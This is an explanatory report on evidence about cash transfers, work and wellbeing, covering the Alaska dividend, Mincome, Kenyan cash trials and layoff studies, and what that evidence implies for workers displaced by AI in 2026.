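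Retirement changed other things too. Average income rose by about 6 percent, and a pension is more secure than a benefit the state can take away. Retirees also no longer had to deal with the employment service, which may have helped them, as it may have helped recipients in Finland. People who had been looking for work just before they retired seemed to gain more than those who had not, though the difference is only borderline significant. But for most of the period, German rules let unemployed people over 58 draw benefits without having to accept a job, so many of them had been free of these duties well before they retired.

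Two further results fit the social norms explanation. After the researchers adjusted for health, income and other changes, the gain was clear among men but less certain among women, who may have faced less pressure to have a job. In a later summary, Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was larger among people whose retirement was imposed on them. This makes it less likely that the gain appeared simply because people retired when their lives were improving.

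Earlier research by Knabe and others found that long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, even though they were much less satisfied with their lives. They were sadder during similar activities but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. A survey that measures only daily mood could therefore miss the harm unemployment does to a person's standing.

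Studies in Britain, Australia and elsewhere have found that unemployment lowers life satisfaction less in regions where many people are out of work, perhaps because there is less shame in it there. Marienthal is a reason not to rely on this effect. Almost everyone in the town was unemployed, and many still sank into resignation or apathy, although poverty was surely part of the reason.

### How much work is enough?

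Kamerāde and colleagues asked how many hours a person needs to work to get the mental health benefit. They used yearly answers from 84,993 people in Britain between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's answers from times when they worked different hours. This removes the influence of lasting differences between people, such as personality.

Unemployed people who started working for eight hours a week or less improved by about one point on a 36-point scale of mental health (1.1 for men and 0.9 for women). Longer hours added little for women, whose gain stayed close to one point at up to 24 hours. The estimates for men are uneven, ranging from 0.9 points at 21 to 24 hours to 2.0 at 25 to 28, so men may gain something from a longer week. Among people who already had jobs, mental health varied little with hours, up to 48 a week.

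Men who had been out of the labor force, for example because of illness or caring for family, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week. Their life satisfaction, however, rose with much shorter hours.

These jobs were not assigned at random. Someone recovering from depression may take a Saturday job because they already feel better, and the job would then appear to have caused the recovery. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting for how far health limited people's work, but they couldn't eliminate it. The Rohingya trial makes the finding more believable because workers were chosen by lottery, and working 7.5 hours a week was enough to improve their mental health.

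The estimates also hold household income constant. A job of eight hours a week may protect a person's mental health, but they would need other income to pay the rent. If machines take over much of the work, the researchers favor sharing out the rest by keeping all adults in employment and making the working week much shorter, according to the University of Cambridge, where several of them work.

### Bad jobs and chosen work

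A job can also fail to provide what Jahoda described. Senhu Wang, one of the British researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that work does not bring the same benefits when people face disrespect or insecure contracts. Peter Butterworth and colleagues (2011) found in Australian survey data that people who moved from unemployment into the worst jobs, with high demands, little control and little security, ended up in worse mental health than those who stayed unemployed.

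The Austrian and Rohingya results therefore apply to decent jobs. The Austrian program fitted the work to each person's health and interests, and the refugees' employer never threatened to dismiss them. Neither result shows that pushing people into whatever work is available would benefit them. But a job does not have to be prestigious to matter to the person doing it. Hussam and colleagues cite research on occupations that sociologists had described as useless or alienating, in which 94 percent of workers considered their own work meaningful.

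Ireland has tried paying people for work they chose themselves, whether or not it sells. From 2022 its Basic Income for the Arts paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week for three years. A lottery picked them from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, and some of those not picked served as a control group. The government's evaluation found that recipients spent more time on their art and reported less anxiety and depression than the control group. In October 2025 the government announced a successor scheme for 2026.

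The Irish payment removed some of the pressure to earn from people who already had a vocation, colleagues and an answer when asked what they do. It is encouraging evidence that people can keep doing useful things without a market wage. We can learn much less from it about people who would have to find something useful to do after losing a job. Artists who apply for a grant are also unusually committed to their work.

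### Do people need jobs, or what jobs supply?

Many people read this research as showing that adults need employment, and the refugees are the best evidence for that view. They already had company, regular prayers and plenty of free time, and they could have gone for walks and counted their neighbors at any point. They didn't until someone employed them to do it, and then most of them would have continued the work without pay. Recipients in Texas and Illinois who worked less likewise spent most of the extra time on leisure, not on a substitute for the job.

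Others conclude that people need structure, contact and status, and that jobs are only the usual way to get them. German pensioners became more satisfied without a job. In the Austrian program, employment is also hard to separate from other institutions. Most participants had gone a year or more without being hired by an ordinary employer, and over half of those who found work found it in an enterprise that the state had set up to give them something useful to do.

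None of these studies tested whether unpaid activities can provide the same benefits as a paid job. A trial could settle this by giving everyone the same income and randomly assigning each person to a part-time job, to equal hours of volunteering or study, or to neither. If the volunteers and students did as well as the workers, other institutions could provide the benefits that employment provides now. If only the workers did better than people who got just the money, being paid for the work would itself be important.

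So far, the evidence that paid work gives people social standing is stronger than the evidence for the other benefits Jahoda listed. Apart from mental health itself, the refugees' clearest gain was in how they ranked themselves within their families. In Austria, recognition improved more than any other latent benefit. The most likely reason German pensioners felt better is that their social category changed. Neither the refugee trial nor the Austrian one found clear gains from social contact or time structure, though the Austrian trial was too small to rule them out.

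This supports the second view, but it also makes the task harder. A government can open a workshop or pay for a course, which gives people who attend company and a timetable. It has much less influence over whether their families and neighbors respect them for attending. Pensioners get that respect partly because nearly everyone expects to draw a pension, usually after decades of work. A healthy 35-year-old living on a monthly payment is not yet accepted in the same way.

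## What changes when the payment is permanent or reaches everyone?

People might think differently of someone who lives on a payment if it were permanent and all their neighbors received it too. Most of the trials can't test this, because they paid a small number of people for a few years. Their results on work have the same limitation.

### Why short trials can mislead in either direction

A short trial can understate how much people would reduce their work if the payments were permanent. Suppose Dana, who earns $600 a week, gets an extra $230 a week for three years, or about $36,000 in total. If she spreads this over the next 35 years, she is only about $20 a week richer and has little reason to work less. She will also need her job when the trial ends, and after three years away she might not get it back. A permanent payment would make her richer by the full $230 a week. The understatement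 is smaller if people spend the money as it arrives, as most recipients in Texas and Illinois seem to have done.

A short trial can also exaggerate the fall in work. If Dana's benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar she earns, an hour off costs her $7.50 during the trial and $15 afterward. This gives her a reason to take time off during the trial instead of later, perhaps to retrain or repair her house. The payments in Texas and Illinois did not shrink with earnings, so this bias matters less there. Permanent payments of the same size would probably have reduced work more than these temporary ones did, if wages and everything else had stayed the same.

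The American experiments of the late 1960s and 1970s had both problems. They tested a negative income tax, which guarantees a minimum to families with no income and withdraws part of it as they earn. In 1985 the economist Philip Robins compared the four experiments and found that husbands worked about two weeks less a year, and wives and single mothers about three weeks less. These reductions reflect both the extra income and the lower gain from working when benefits are withdrawn, so they would overstate the response to a payment that people keep in full. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) cites estimates of the effect of extra income alone, drawn from these experiments and from lottery winners. By these estimates, a 10 percent increase in unearned income reduces earnings by about 1 percent.

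Paying only a few people also leaves their surroundings unchanged. A recipient who quits still has friends who leave for work every morning and may think less of anyone who doesn't. Employers can replace a few workers who cut their hours without raising wages, but if many cut back, employers might have to pay more, which would draw some people back to work. Shops and landlords might also raise prices. Economists call such changes in wages, prices and hiring general equilibrium effects, and they appear only when a large share of an economy receives the money.

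No rich country has permanently paid everyone enough to live on. The nearest evidence comes from programs that met some of these conditions, and how long the payments are promised to last seems to matter. In Kenya, villagers promised twelve years of payments started more businesses than those promised two.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

Since 1982 Alaska has paid almost all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. Adults and children get the same amount, which has usually been more than $1,000 since 1996.

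Almost everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so there is no control group within the state. Jones and Marinescu used a technique called synthetic control to build one from a weighted average of other states that resembled Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in employment, age, sex, education and industry. For employment, the states were Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Before the dividend began, 63.9 percent of people aged 16 or over had a job in both Alaska and the "synthetic Alaska", so a gap that opened later could be an effect of the dividend.

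From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was almost the same as in synthetic Alaska, averaging 0.1 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, a 17 percent increase, and most of the change seems to have been among married women.

Jones and Marinescu checked whether such gaps could be due to chance by repeating the comparison 1,836 times, as if a dividend had begun in other states or other years. About 94 percent of these comparisons showed a larger gap in employment than Alaska's, but only 2 percent showed a larger gap in part-time work. The part-time result depends on the choice of states, though. When they used the same weighted average of states for both outcomes, the increase in part-time work shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer significant, while employment was 3.2 points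 higher than in synthetic Alaska.

Lottery studies imply that a dividend of this size should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think the dividend also created jobs, because Alaskans spent it in local shops and restaurants. From studies of government spending, they estimate that this would raise employment by about 1 point, leaving a fall of 0.7. Consistent with this explanation, employment seemed to fall in industries that sell outside Alaska but not in those that serve local customers. But the comparison states matched Alaska poorly in this analysis. The confidence interval for overall employment also includes a fall of 1.7 points, so the dividend may not have created any jobs.

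The dividend is small, too. The average household gets about $3,900 a year, a third of what a single recipient got in Texas and Illinois. Jones and Marinescu reply that the dividend is worth about $119,000 over a lifetime, more than most of the prizes in the lottery study they used. That is a good answer if people reduce their work in proportion to the money, but a payment that covers rent and food lets a person quit a job, and $3,900 a year doesn't. Alaska's experience makes it unlikely that a small permanent dividend would cause large numbers of people to stop working, but it doesn't show what they would do with a payment they could live on.

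Jones and Marinescu did not study wellbeing, but they mention a 2017 survey in which 40 percent of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, and 20 percent said it had made none.

### Casino payments to the Eastern Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has paid its members larger sums since it opened a casino in 1996. The tribe divides about half of the profits equally among its members, whether or not they work, and holds children's shares in trust until they finish high school. The amount varies with the casino's profits, and published figures differ. Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter* gives about $4,000 a year for each adult, while *Annual Research Review*, a 2024 survey of American studies, gives about $6,000 for each person.

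Randall Akee and colleagues found in 2010 that the payments did not affect whether mothers or fathers were in the labor force, according to *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* (Gibson, Hearty and Craig, 2020). A couple could receive around $10,000 a year, close to the amount that reduced employment in Texas and Illinois. The casino may have hidden a similar reduction by bringing new jobs to the area. Some parents may also have cut their hours without leaving the labor force.

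The evidence on children's mental health covers an unusually long period. In 1993, researchers began interviewing 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13 in the area for the Great Smoky Mountains Study. About a quarter of the children were American Indian. The researchers already had several years of interviews when the casino opened, so they could compare how children changed in families with and without payments.

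The benefits differed by age. In childhood, the payments reduced behavioral disorders but not anxiety or depression, according to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, a review of research methods. In early adulthood, recipients had fewer problems with alcohol and cannabis. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, interviewed participants again at ages 25 and 30. After adjusting for differences from before the casino, they found that people whose families had received payments reported 67 percent fewer symptoms of anxiety and 49 percent fewer of depression. The two groups no longer differed in alcohol problems.

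These differences are very large, and the payments may not explain all of them. The tribe spent the other half of the profits on its community, including health care, education and housing. Its young members also began receiving their own payments at 18. Every family that got the money was American Indian and nearly all the others were not, so any other difference between the communities could affect the comparison.

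Copeland and colleagues argue that the childhood payments mattered, since people did better the longer their families had received them. The youngest children spent six years at home after the payments began and the oldest only two, but both groups received the same payments as adults. This is a good argument, but the main analysis also includes children who were not American Indian and counts them as having zero years of payments, so a difference between the communities could produce part of the trend. Comparing only American Indian children of different ages avoids this problem but leaves about 100 people in each age group.

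Parents' gains may also have lasted longer than those in Texas and Illinois. Gibson and colleagues report that parents became less likely to seek mental health support, and that this was still true four years after the payments started. This would fit the idea that a payment with no end date gives more lasting relief, although people can stop seeking help without feeling better.

### When a whole Canadian town was eligible

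From late 1974 to 1979, Canada's federal government and the province of Manitoba paid families a guaranteed income in an experiment called Mincome. In some places they paid randomly chosen families, but in the town of Dauphin and the countryside around it, every family could take part. A family with no other income received 60 percent of an official low-income threshold, and the payment shrank by 50 cents for each dollar earned. About a third of Dauphin's families had incomes low enough to qualify, many of them for only small sums.

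Calnitsky and Latner (2014) found that labor market participation in Dauphin fell by 11.3 percentage points. They attribute nearly 30 percent of the fall, or a little over 3 points, to the whole community being eligible. People may find it easier to stop working when their neighbors can too, because there is less shame in it and more company during the day. If the estimate is right, a trial that paid scattered families would have missed this part of the effect. The total drop is much larger than the 4-point fall in Texas and Illinois, but the two are hard to compare because Mincome also halved what many people gained from working.

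Evidence from Bangladesh and Germany suggests that joblessness hurts partly because others expect people to work. If so, a town where everyone is eligible for the payment might have more people out of work, but each of them might feel less ashamed and less unhappy about it.

Forget (2011), in *The Town with No Poverty*, compared the hospital records of Dauphin residents with those of similar people elsewhere in Manitoba and found that admissions fell by 8.5 percent relative to the comparison group. The drop was notable in admissions for mental health problems, accidents and injuries. Forget suggested that the guarantee relieved stress even among families who never drew on it, because they knew it was there. Supporters of basic income have often cited the result as evidence that lower health care spending could cover part of such a program's cost.

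Green (2021), in *A Reanalysis of ‘The Town with No Poverty’*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. In the early 1970s Dauphin's residents went to the hospital more than the comparison group, but the gap was already shrinking before Mincome began. At that pace it would have closed by about 1979 or 1980 without any payments. The payments also can't easily explain why the gap kept moving in the same direction for years after they stopped, with one of the largest drops in the first year without them.

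When Green accounted for the long-run trend and counted only the years with payments, hospital use in Dauphin was about 5 percent higher than expected. People may have used the money to take time off for treatment they had put off, much as recipients in Texas and Illinois used more medical care. But Green assumed that the trend would have continued in a straight line and had only five years of data from before the payments. The reanalysis therefore gives more reason to doubt the 8.5 percent fall than to believe there was a rise. Forget also found no effect on babies' birth weight, which is a more direct measure of health than hospital visits.

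### What happened to prices in Kenya

The best evidence on prices comes from a large trial of one-time payments in Siaya, Kenya. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied 653 villages with about 300,000 people. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households with thatched roofs, a sign of poverty. At the program's peak, a year's payments to the chosen villages equaled more than 15 percent of their economic output.

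The researchers used two lotteries to trace the effects on people who were not paid. The first assigned groups of villages to a high or low concentration of payments. The second chose villages to receive payments, two thirds of them in high-concentration groups and one third in the others. They could then see whether shops, wages and prices changed more where more cash had arrived nearby.

Prices rose by 0.1 percent on average, and by less than half a percent in the month when each market area received the most cash. Recipient households did not work fewer hours. Households that received nothing were spending 13 percent more a year and a half after the payments began, mostly because they earned more in wages. Niehaus, the GiveDirectly co-founder, was also one of the researchers, but the team published several analysis plans in advance.

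Spending spreads because one person's purchase is another person's income. Egger and colleagues estimate that recipients spent about 76 cents of each dollar on things produced locally. If the people who earned those 76 cents spent the same share, they would add another 58 cents, and the next group would add 44. All the rounds together would add up to about $3.20 of extra local output for each dollar given (0.76 ÷ 0.24). When the team measured the increase directly, it found about $2.50 per dollar, known as the multiplier. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to $5.

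The villages could produce more without raising prices much because they had a lot of slack, meaning workers and equipment that were idle for part of the day. A miller who spends hours waiting for customers can grind more maize without buying another mill or hiring anyone. For *Slack and Economic Development*, Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) surveyed Kenyan businesses and discreetly watched some of their workers. Workers in the villages were busy less than half the time, compared with 85 percent of the time in four large Nairobi markets. About 40 percent of businesses in rural markets, but only 3 percent in the Nairobi markets, said they could produce a tenth more at no extra cost.

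Walker and colleagues also built a model of the Siaya economy in which many small businesses have spare capacity. It produced a multiplier of 1.5, lower than the trial had measured, and inflation of 1.3 percent, which was higher. The trial may have missed some inflation because people can shop in several markets. When prices rise in one, shoppers go elsewhere and push up prices there too, so the difference in prices between places is smaller than the overall rise.

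In the model, output rises less and prices rise more where businesses have less spare capacity. Businesses in rich countries usually have less, so the 0.1 percent figure is a poor forecast for those countries. Housing is a particular concern because landlords can raise rents if everyone in a city with few empty apartments gets $1,000 a month. The payment would then buy less than it did in a small trial.

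### Who pays for it

Oil revenue built Alaska's fund, casino customers paid the Cherokee, two governments paid Dauphin, and foreign donors paid the Kenyan villages, so almost nobody who received the money had to pay noticeably higher taxes for it. Jones and Marinescu point out that a government would have to raise taxes or cut other spending to fund a universal basic income, and that the policy's effects would depend on which it chose.

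Funding the transfers through taxes would weaken the boost to local spending. Suppose the better-off households in a Kenyan village had paid for them through a tax, and would otherwise have spent 60 cents of each taxed dollar on local goods. Poor recipients spend 76 cents of each dollar on local goods, so each dollar transferred would add only 16 cents of local spending in the first round.

A tax on wages would also change the effect on work. Suppose the government pays every adult $230 a week and funds this with an extra 25 percent tax on wages. Dana, who earns $600 a week, pays $150 in extra tax and ends up $80 better off, but an extra hour of work now earns her $11.25 instead of $15. A colleague who earns $920 pays $230 and gains nothing, but also keeps less from each extra hour. People who earn more than that become poorer, which may lead some of them to work more. Compared with recipients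 in Texas and Illinois, most workers under a tax-funded scheme would gain much less money or lose some, and all of them would keep less of each extra dollar they earned.

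## How does losing a job to AI differ from receiving extra cash?

The trials measured what happens when people get money while work is still available. A government planning for AI is more worried about displacement, the loss of a job because a person is no longer needed to do the work. Whether the trial results apply to displaced workers is a question of external validity, the extent to which a result holds for other people, places, times and policies.

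Cash transfer trials can help predict how much better off displaced workers would be with a payment than without one, but they can't show whether a payment would leave those workers as well off as they were in their jobs.

### A raise compared with a pay cut

Households in the Texas and Illinois trial had an average income of about $29,900 in 2019, according to Vivalt and colleagues, and the payment added $12,000 a year. For someone who had just lost a $60,000 job, the same payment would replace only a fifth of the lost salary.

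| | Yearly income before | Yearly income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average household in the Texas and Illinois trial | $29,900 | $41,900 | +40% |
| Single worker who loses a $60,000 job and gets $12,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 | −80% |
| The same worker with a partner who earns $40,000 | $100,000 | $52,000 | −48% |

These figures are before tax and leave out the small drop in recipients' earnings. A single American who earns $60,000 takes home about $50,000, so the fall in income after tax is about 76 percent.

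The percentages also understate how much larger the pay cut is than the raise. Life satisfaction tends to rise with the proportional change in income, so doubling a small income matters about as much as doubling a large one. The trial multiplied household income by 1.4, while the single worker's income falls to a fifth of what it was. Undoing that loss would take almost five successive raises of 40 percent.

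A displaced worker also already has bills to match the old salary, whereas recipients in Texas and Illinois could choose whether to take on larger commitments. In many American cities, $1,000 a month doesn't cover the rent on a one-bedroom apartment, let alone a mortgage and a car loan.

Yet the payment is likely to help this worker more than it helped most trial participants, because once savings and unemployment insurance run out, the worker would have nothing to live on without the $12,000. In Kenya, cash reduced hunger most when hunger was common, as it was during the 2020 lockdown. The evidence for a larger benefit is good for basic needs such as food, but weaker for mental health. Even with the payment, the worker is likely to be much worse off than before losing the job, which follows almost directly from the drop in income.

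### What happens to people after mass layoffs

The best evidence on job displacement comes from workers whose employers suddenly shrank. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, used records of men in Pennsylvania who had worked mainly for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce had fallen at least 30 percent below its peak. They compared the death rates of displaced men with those of similar men who were not displaced.

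In the year after losing their jobs, men died at a rate 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. If 3 in 1,000 men of a given age would normally die in a year, that means 4.5 to 6 in 1,000. The increase shrank over time but was still 10 to 15 percent 20 years later. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age had little or no increase in risk.

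Firms might have dismissed their least healthy workers, who would have died younger anyway. Sullivan and von Wachter checked this by also comparing whole firms, including the men who kept their jobs, and got consistent results. Dismissing the sickest workers can't skew this comparison because it includes everyone who worked at each firm.

Lost pay may explain much of the long-run harm. Losing their jobs lowered the men's long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate, from the general relationship between earnings and death rates, that the drop could account for 50 to 75 percent of the lasting increase in deaths. More erratic earnings could account for another 20 to 25 percent.

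If that is right, a payment large enough to replace the lost earnings might prevent most of the lasting harm. But the calculation assumes that low earnings cause poor health, and the two are linked partly because ill people earn less. In the Texas and Illinois trial, extra cash improved health far less than a similar calculation would have predicted.

In the long run, the displaced men were not significantly less likely to be employed than other men, so they typically lost a good job and ended up in a worse-paid one. Layoff studies may therefore understate the harm to a worker who never finds another job.

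The European studies that Sullivan and von Wachter summarize have mixed results. Displaced workers had higher death rates in Norway and Sweden but not in Finland. Job loss worsened men's mental health in Austria but not in Denmark. European workers often have universal health insurance and tend to lose less of their earnings, which may explain why the harm is less consistent there. Austria doesn't fit this explanation well, because men's mental health suffered even though job loss reduced earnings only slightly.

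The largest review of unemployment and mental health, by the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009), combined more than 300 estimates from around the world. Unemployed people scored about half a standard deviation worse than people with jobs, and 34 percent of them had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of the employed. Some of this gap exists because distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs and stay out of work. But the review also found that people's distress rose after they lost a job and fell after they found one, and studies of factory closures also suggested that losing a job increases distress. The payments in Texas and Illinois reduced stress by about 0.1 standard deviations in their first year, and the German payments improved mental health by about 0.3.

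Paul and Moser found that unemployment did more damage in countries with weak unemployment protection, so benefits seem to soften the harm, though they probably can't remove it. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed German men over several years and found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. This fits the evidence that work also gives people a recognized place in society.

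Losing a job can also harm the worker's family. Stevens, an economist at the University of California, Davis, lists divorce, lower fertility and worse health and schooling for children among the documented consequences of displacement. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, uses medical and death records to study how a man's job loss affects the health of both members of a couple. A payment to the displaced worker would have to make up for some of these losses too.

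### Leaving a job by choice

Most recipients in Texas and Illinois who stopped working because of the payments did so by choice. They were probably the people who liked their jobs least or had the best use for the time. When an employer replaces a department with software, it also dismisses people who would never have quit for $1,000 a month. Even if researchers had found that those who stopped working were happier, this would be little evidence about people who chose to keep their jobs.

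Retirement is a more direct comparison, since willing and unwilling retirees both end up with a pension and no job. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found in German survey data that willing retirees were about as satisfied with their lives as before. They were less happy with their income but happier with their free time. Unwilling retirees became less satisfied overall. The two groups may also have differed in health and savings, so choice may not explain the whole difference.

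Earlier research on the Pennsylvania records suggests something similar about earnings. It found that men who left firms without a mass layoff had no lasting loss of earnings on average. Many of them had presumably moved to better jobs, which is another benefit of choosing when to leave.

The trials therefore probably make life without work look better than it would be for people forced out of their jobs. The reasoning is strong, but nobody has compared people who chose to stop working with people who lost their jobs when both groups received the same cash payment.

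### The people who would lose work

Recipients in Finland's trial were unemployed and had little recent work history, and most in the American trials had low incomes. AI may affect a different group. Its abilities overlap heavily with office work such as programming, writing, customer service and administration, which employs many educated people on middle or high incomes.

Educated workers tend to have more savings and better chances of finding another job. Paul and Moser found that unemployment caused less distress among white-collar workers than among blue-collar workers. But in the past, white-collar workers could usually look for another office job, and that advantage would shrink if AI took over many kinds of office work at once. A fixed payment also replaces a smaller share of a higher salary.

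Some workers whose jobs are exposed to AI are poorly placed to cope with losing them. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026) rated American occupations by exposure to AI and by how well their workers could cope with job loss, using measures such as savings, age and skills. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed occupations, 26.5 million were in occupations with an above-average ability to adapt. But 6.1 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, had high exposure and little ability to adapt.

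The trial results probably apply better to a clerk with no savings than to a software engineer with a year's salary in the bank. The clerk's finances resemble those of participants in Texas and Illinois, and $12,000 would replace a larger share of the clerk's pay. No large trial has included many high earners, and it isn't clear whether the differences between trial participants and people who lose jobs to AI make the results too optimistic or too pessimistic overall.

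### When a whole occupation shrinks

Recipients in the American trials could probably find another job if they needed one, which made it safer to take time off. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may have fewer jobs to apply for.

A translator whose employer closes can apply to other agencies. If AI takes over most translation, those agencies will be cutting staff too, and the translator's experience will be worth less to them. Cash can pay for a longer search, but that helps only if suitable jobs are available. Even in the strong American job market of 2022 and 2023, cash recipients who searched longer did not find better jobs.

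Sullivan and von Wachter note that Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, so their figures may overstate the average harm of displacement. But a severe recession may be a fair comparison for the collapse of an occupation. The recession also doesn't fully explain the lost earnings, because researchers found losses of similar size in California, Connecticut and Massachusetts in the 1990s. A lack of alternatives probably makes displacement worse than the trials suggest, but the evidence of how much worse is only indirect.

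Unemployment may be easier to bear where it is common. The economist Andrew Clark (2003) found this among British workers, especially men, and found the same for people whose partner was also out of work.

Later tests produced different results. Using German surveys from 1984 to 2010 and Swiss surveys from 2000 to 2010, Daniel Oesch and Oliver Lipps (2013) found that becoming unemployed reduced wellbeing as much where unemployment was high as where it was low, and that people did not get used to it. High unemployment can make being out of work less shameful but also make it harder to find a job, and the balance between these effects may differ by country. These surveys are weak evidence about a society in which most people have no job, because none of them covers one.

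A country's average health could improve in a recession while the people who lost their jobs became sicker. Overall death rates tend to fall in recessions, which Sullivan and von Wachter argue doesn't contradict their findings. Most people keep their jobs, and the average worker may get more time for healthy activities without losing much lifetime income. The displaced men in their study lost a great deal of income and gained little free time, since most of them eventually worked again.

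### AI and jobs in late 2026

By late 2026, there was no clear sign that AI had caused mass unemployment. The most worrying evidence was about young people looking for their first jobs.

| Country and measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment of people aged 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France: permanent hires of people aged 21–29 since November 2022 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
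| Canada: hiring rate for people aged 15–29, before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. For every 100 young people working in jobs exposed to AI in November 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if young people's employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in other jobs, so the shortfall is 19 percent. A year earlier it was 15 percent. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

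Critics doubt that AI is the cause. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the first version of the result to higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms. They found that declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. But they don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some trends began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

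Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that in France, permanent hiring of young people fell much more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, and that this gap narrows with age. The study it covers, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, also found that fewer contracts were ending. Firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

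In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job losses, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring did fall in jobs that involve a lot of coding, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the researchers, suggested that firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and said that tariffs and changes in immigration also made AI's effect hard to isolate.

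Researchers who find a link between AI exposure and employment find it more in hiring than in dismissals. The Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019 mainly because people had more trouble finding jobs there, while workers continued to leave or lose jobs at a similar rate to those in other occupations. Most people affected so far would therefore not be displaced workers in the strict sense, because they never got the job.

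A graduate who can't find a first job goes from no pay to $12,000, which is a gain but far less than the salary they expected. They may have no other support, because American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings. The trials are a better guide to what cash does for this graduate than for a dismissed manager. But cash can't replace the skills and contacts people gain in a first job. *The Weakest Link*, an analysis of young Canadians' job prospects, cites many studies in which people who started work when jobs were scarce had lower earnings and employment for years.

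The latest monthly job figures are ambiguous. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and the labor force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Carl Weinberg, an economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire. But if discouraged workers had stopped looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would understate the problem. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labor force, so the total doesn't show which explanation is right. In Canada, unemployment fell by 0.3 percentage points to 6.4 percent in the same month,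 and employment rose by 24,000, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026).

These figures describe what firms have done so far, and firms often take years to reorganize around a new technology. Genre and Parpais report that in an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, two thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

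### Does it still matter if cash makes people work less?

Much of the argument over cash transfers is about labor supply. When people work less, the economy produces less and the government collects less tax. If employers need fewer people, however, a fall in labor supply may reduce output and tax revenue much less.

Suppose 100 people in a town want to work but employers need only 90, so ten are unemployed against their will. A new payment then leads four workers to quit, and employers replace them with four of the unemployed. The town produces as much as before, but only six people are unwillingly out of work. If employers had needed all 100 people, the same four departures would have left four jobs empty and reduced what the town produced.

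The number of jobs isn't fixed, and economists call the belief that it is the lump of labor fallacy. When workers are plentiful, wages may fall until hiring them is worthwhile, or new businesses may find uses for them. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, notes that in earlier technological revolutions new jobs made up for those lost. If AI follows that pattern, employers could eventually have used every person who quits.

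AI could break the pattern if it became cheaper than any wage a person could live on. Suppose Dana earns $15 an hour and software can do her work for $3. She could keep her job only by accepting less than $3. New jobs would help her only if AI couldn't do them cheaply too. In that case, the economy would lose almost nothing if a payment led her to stop looking for work.

The usual worry that cash payments lead people to work less still largely applies when AI has replaced some kinds of work but not others. In November 2026 American health care employers added 17,000 jobs while hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000, according to Rainey. A dismissed copywriter can't take over a nurse's shifts without years of training. If a payment to everyone led nurses to work less, patients would wait longer even though many other people were looking for work.

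The government would still rely on workers' taxes to pay for much of the support. The experiments in Texas and Illinois reduced tax revenue only a little because recipients had low earnings, but the loss would be larger if payments led well-paid nurses or engineers to cut their hours.

Working less could also be riskier for young people than it looks. The youngest recipients in Texas and Illinois reduced their work the most, and young people seem the most likely to have been affected by AI so far. Someone who stays out of work at 24, while entry-level jobs are disappearing, may miss the experience needed for the jobs that remain.

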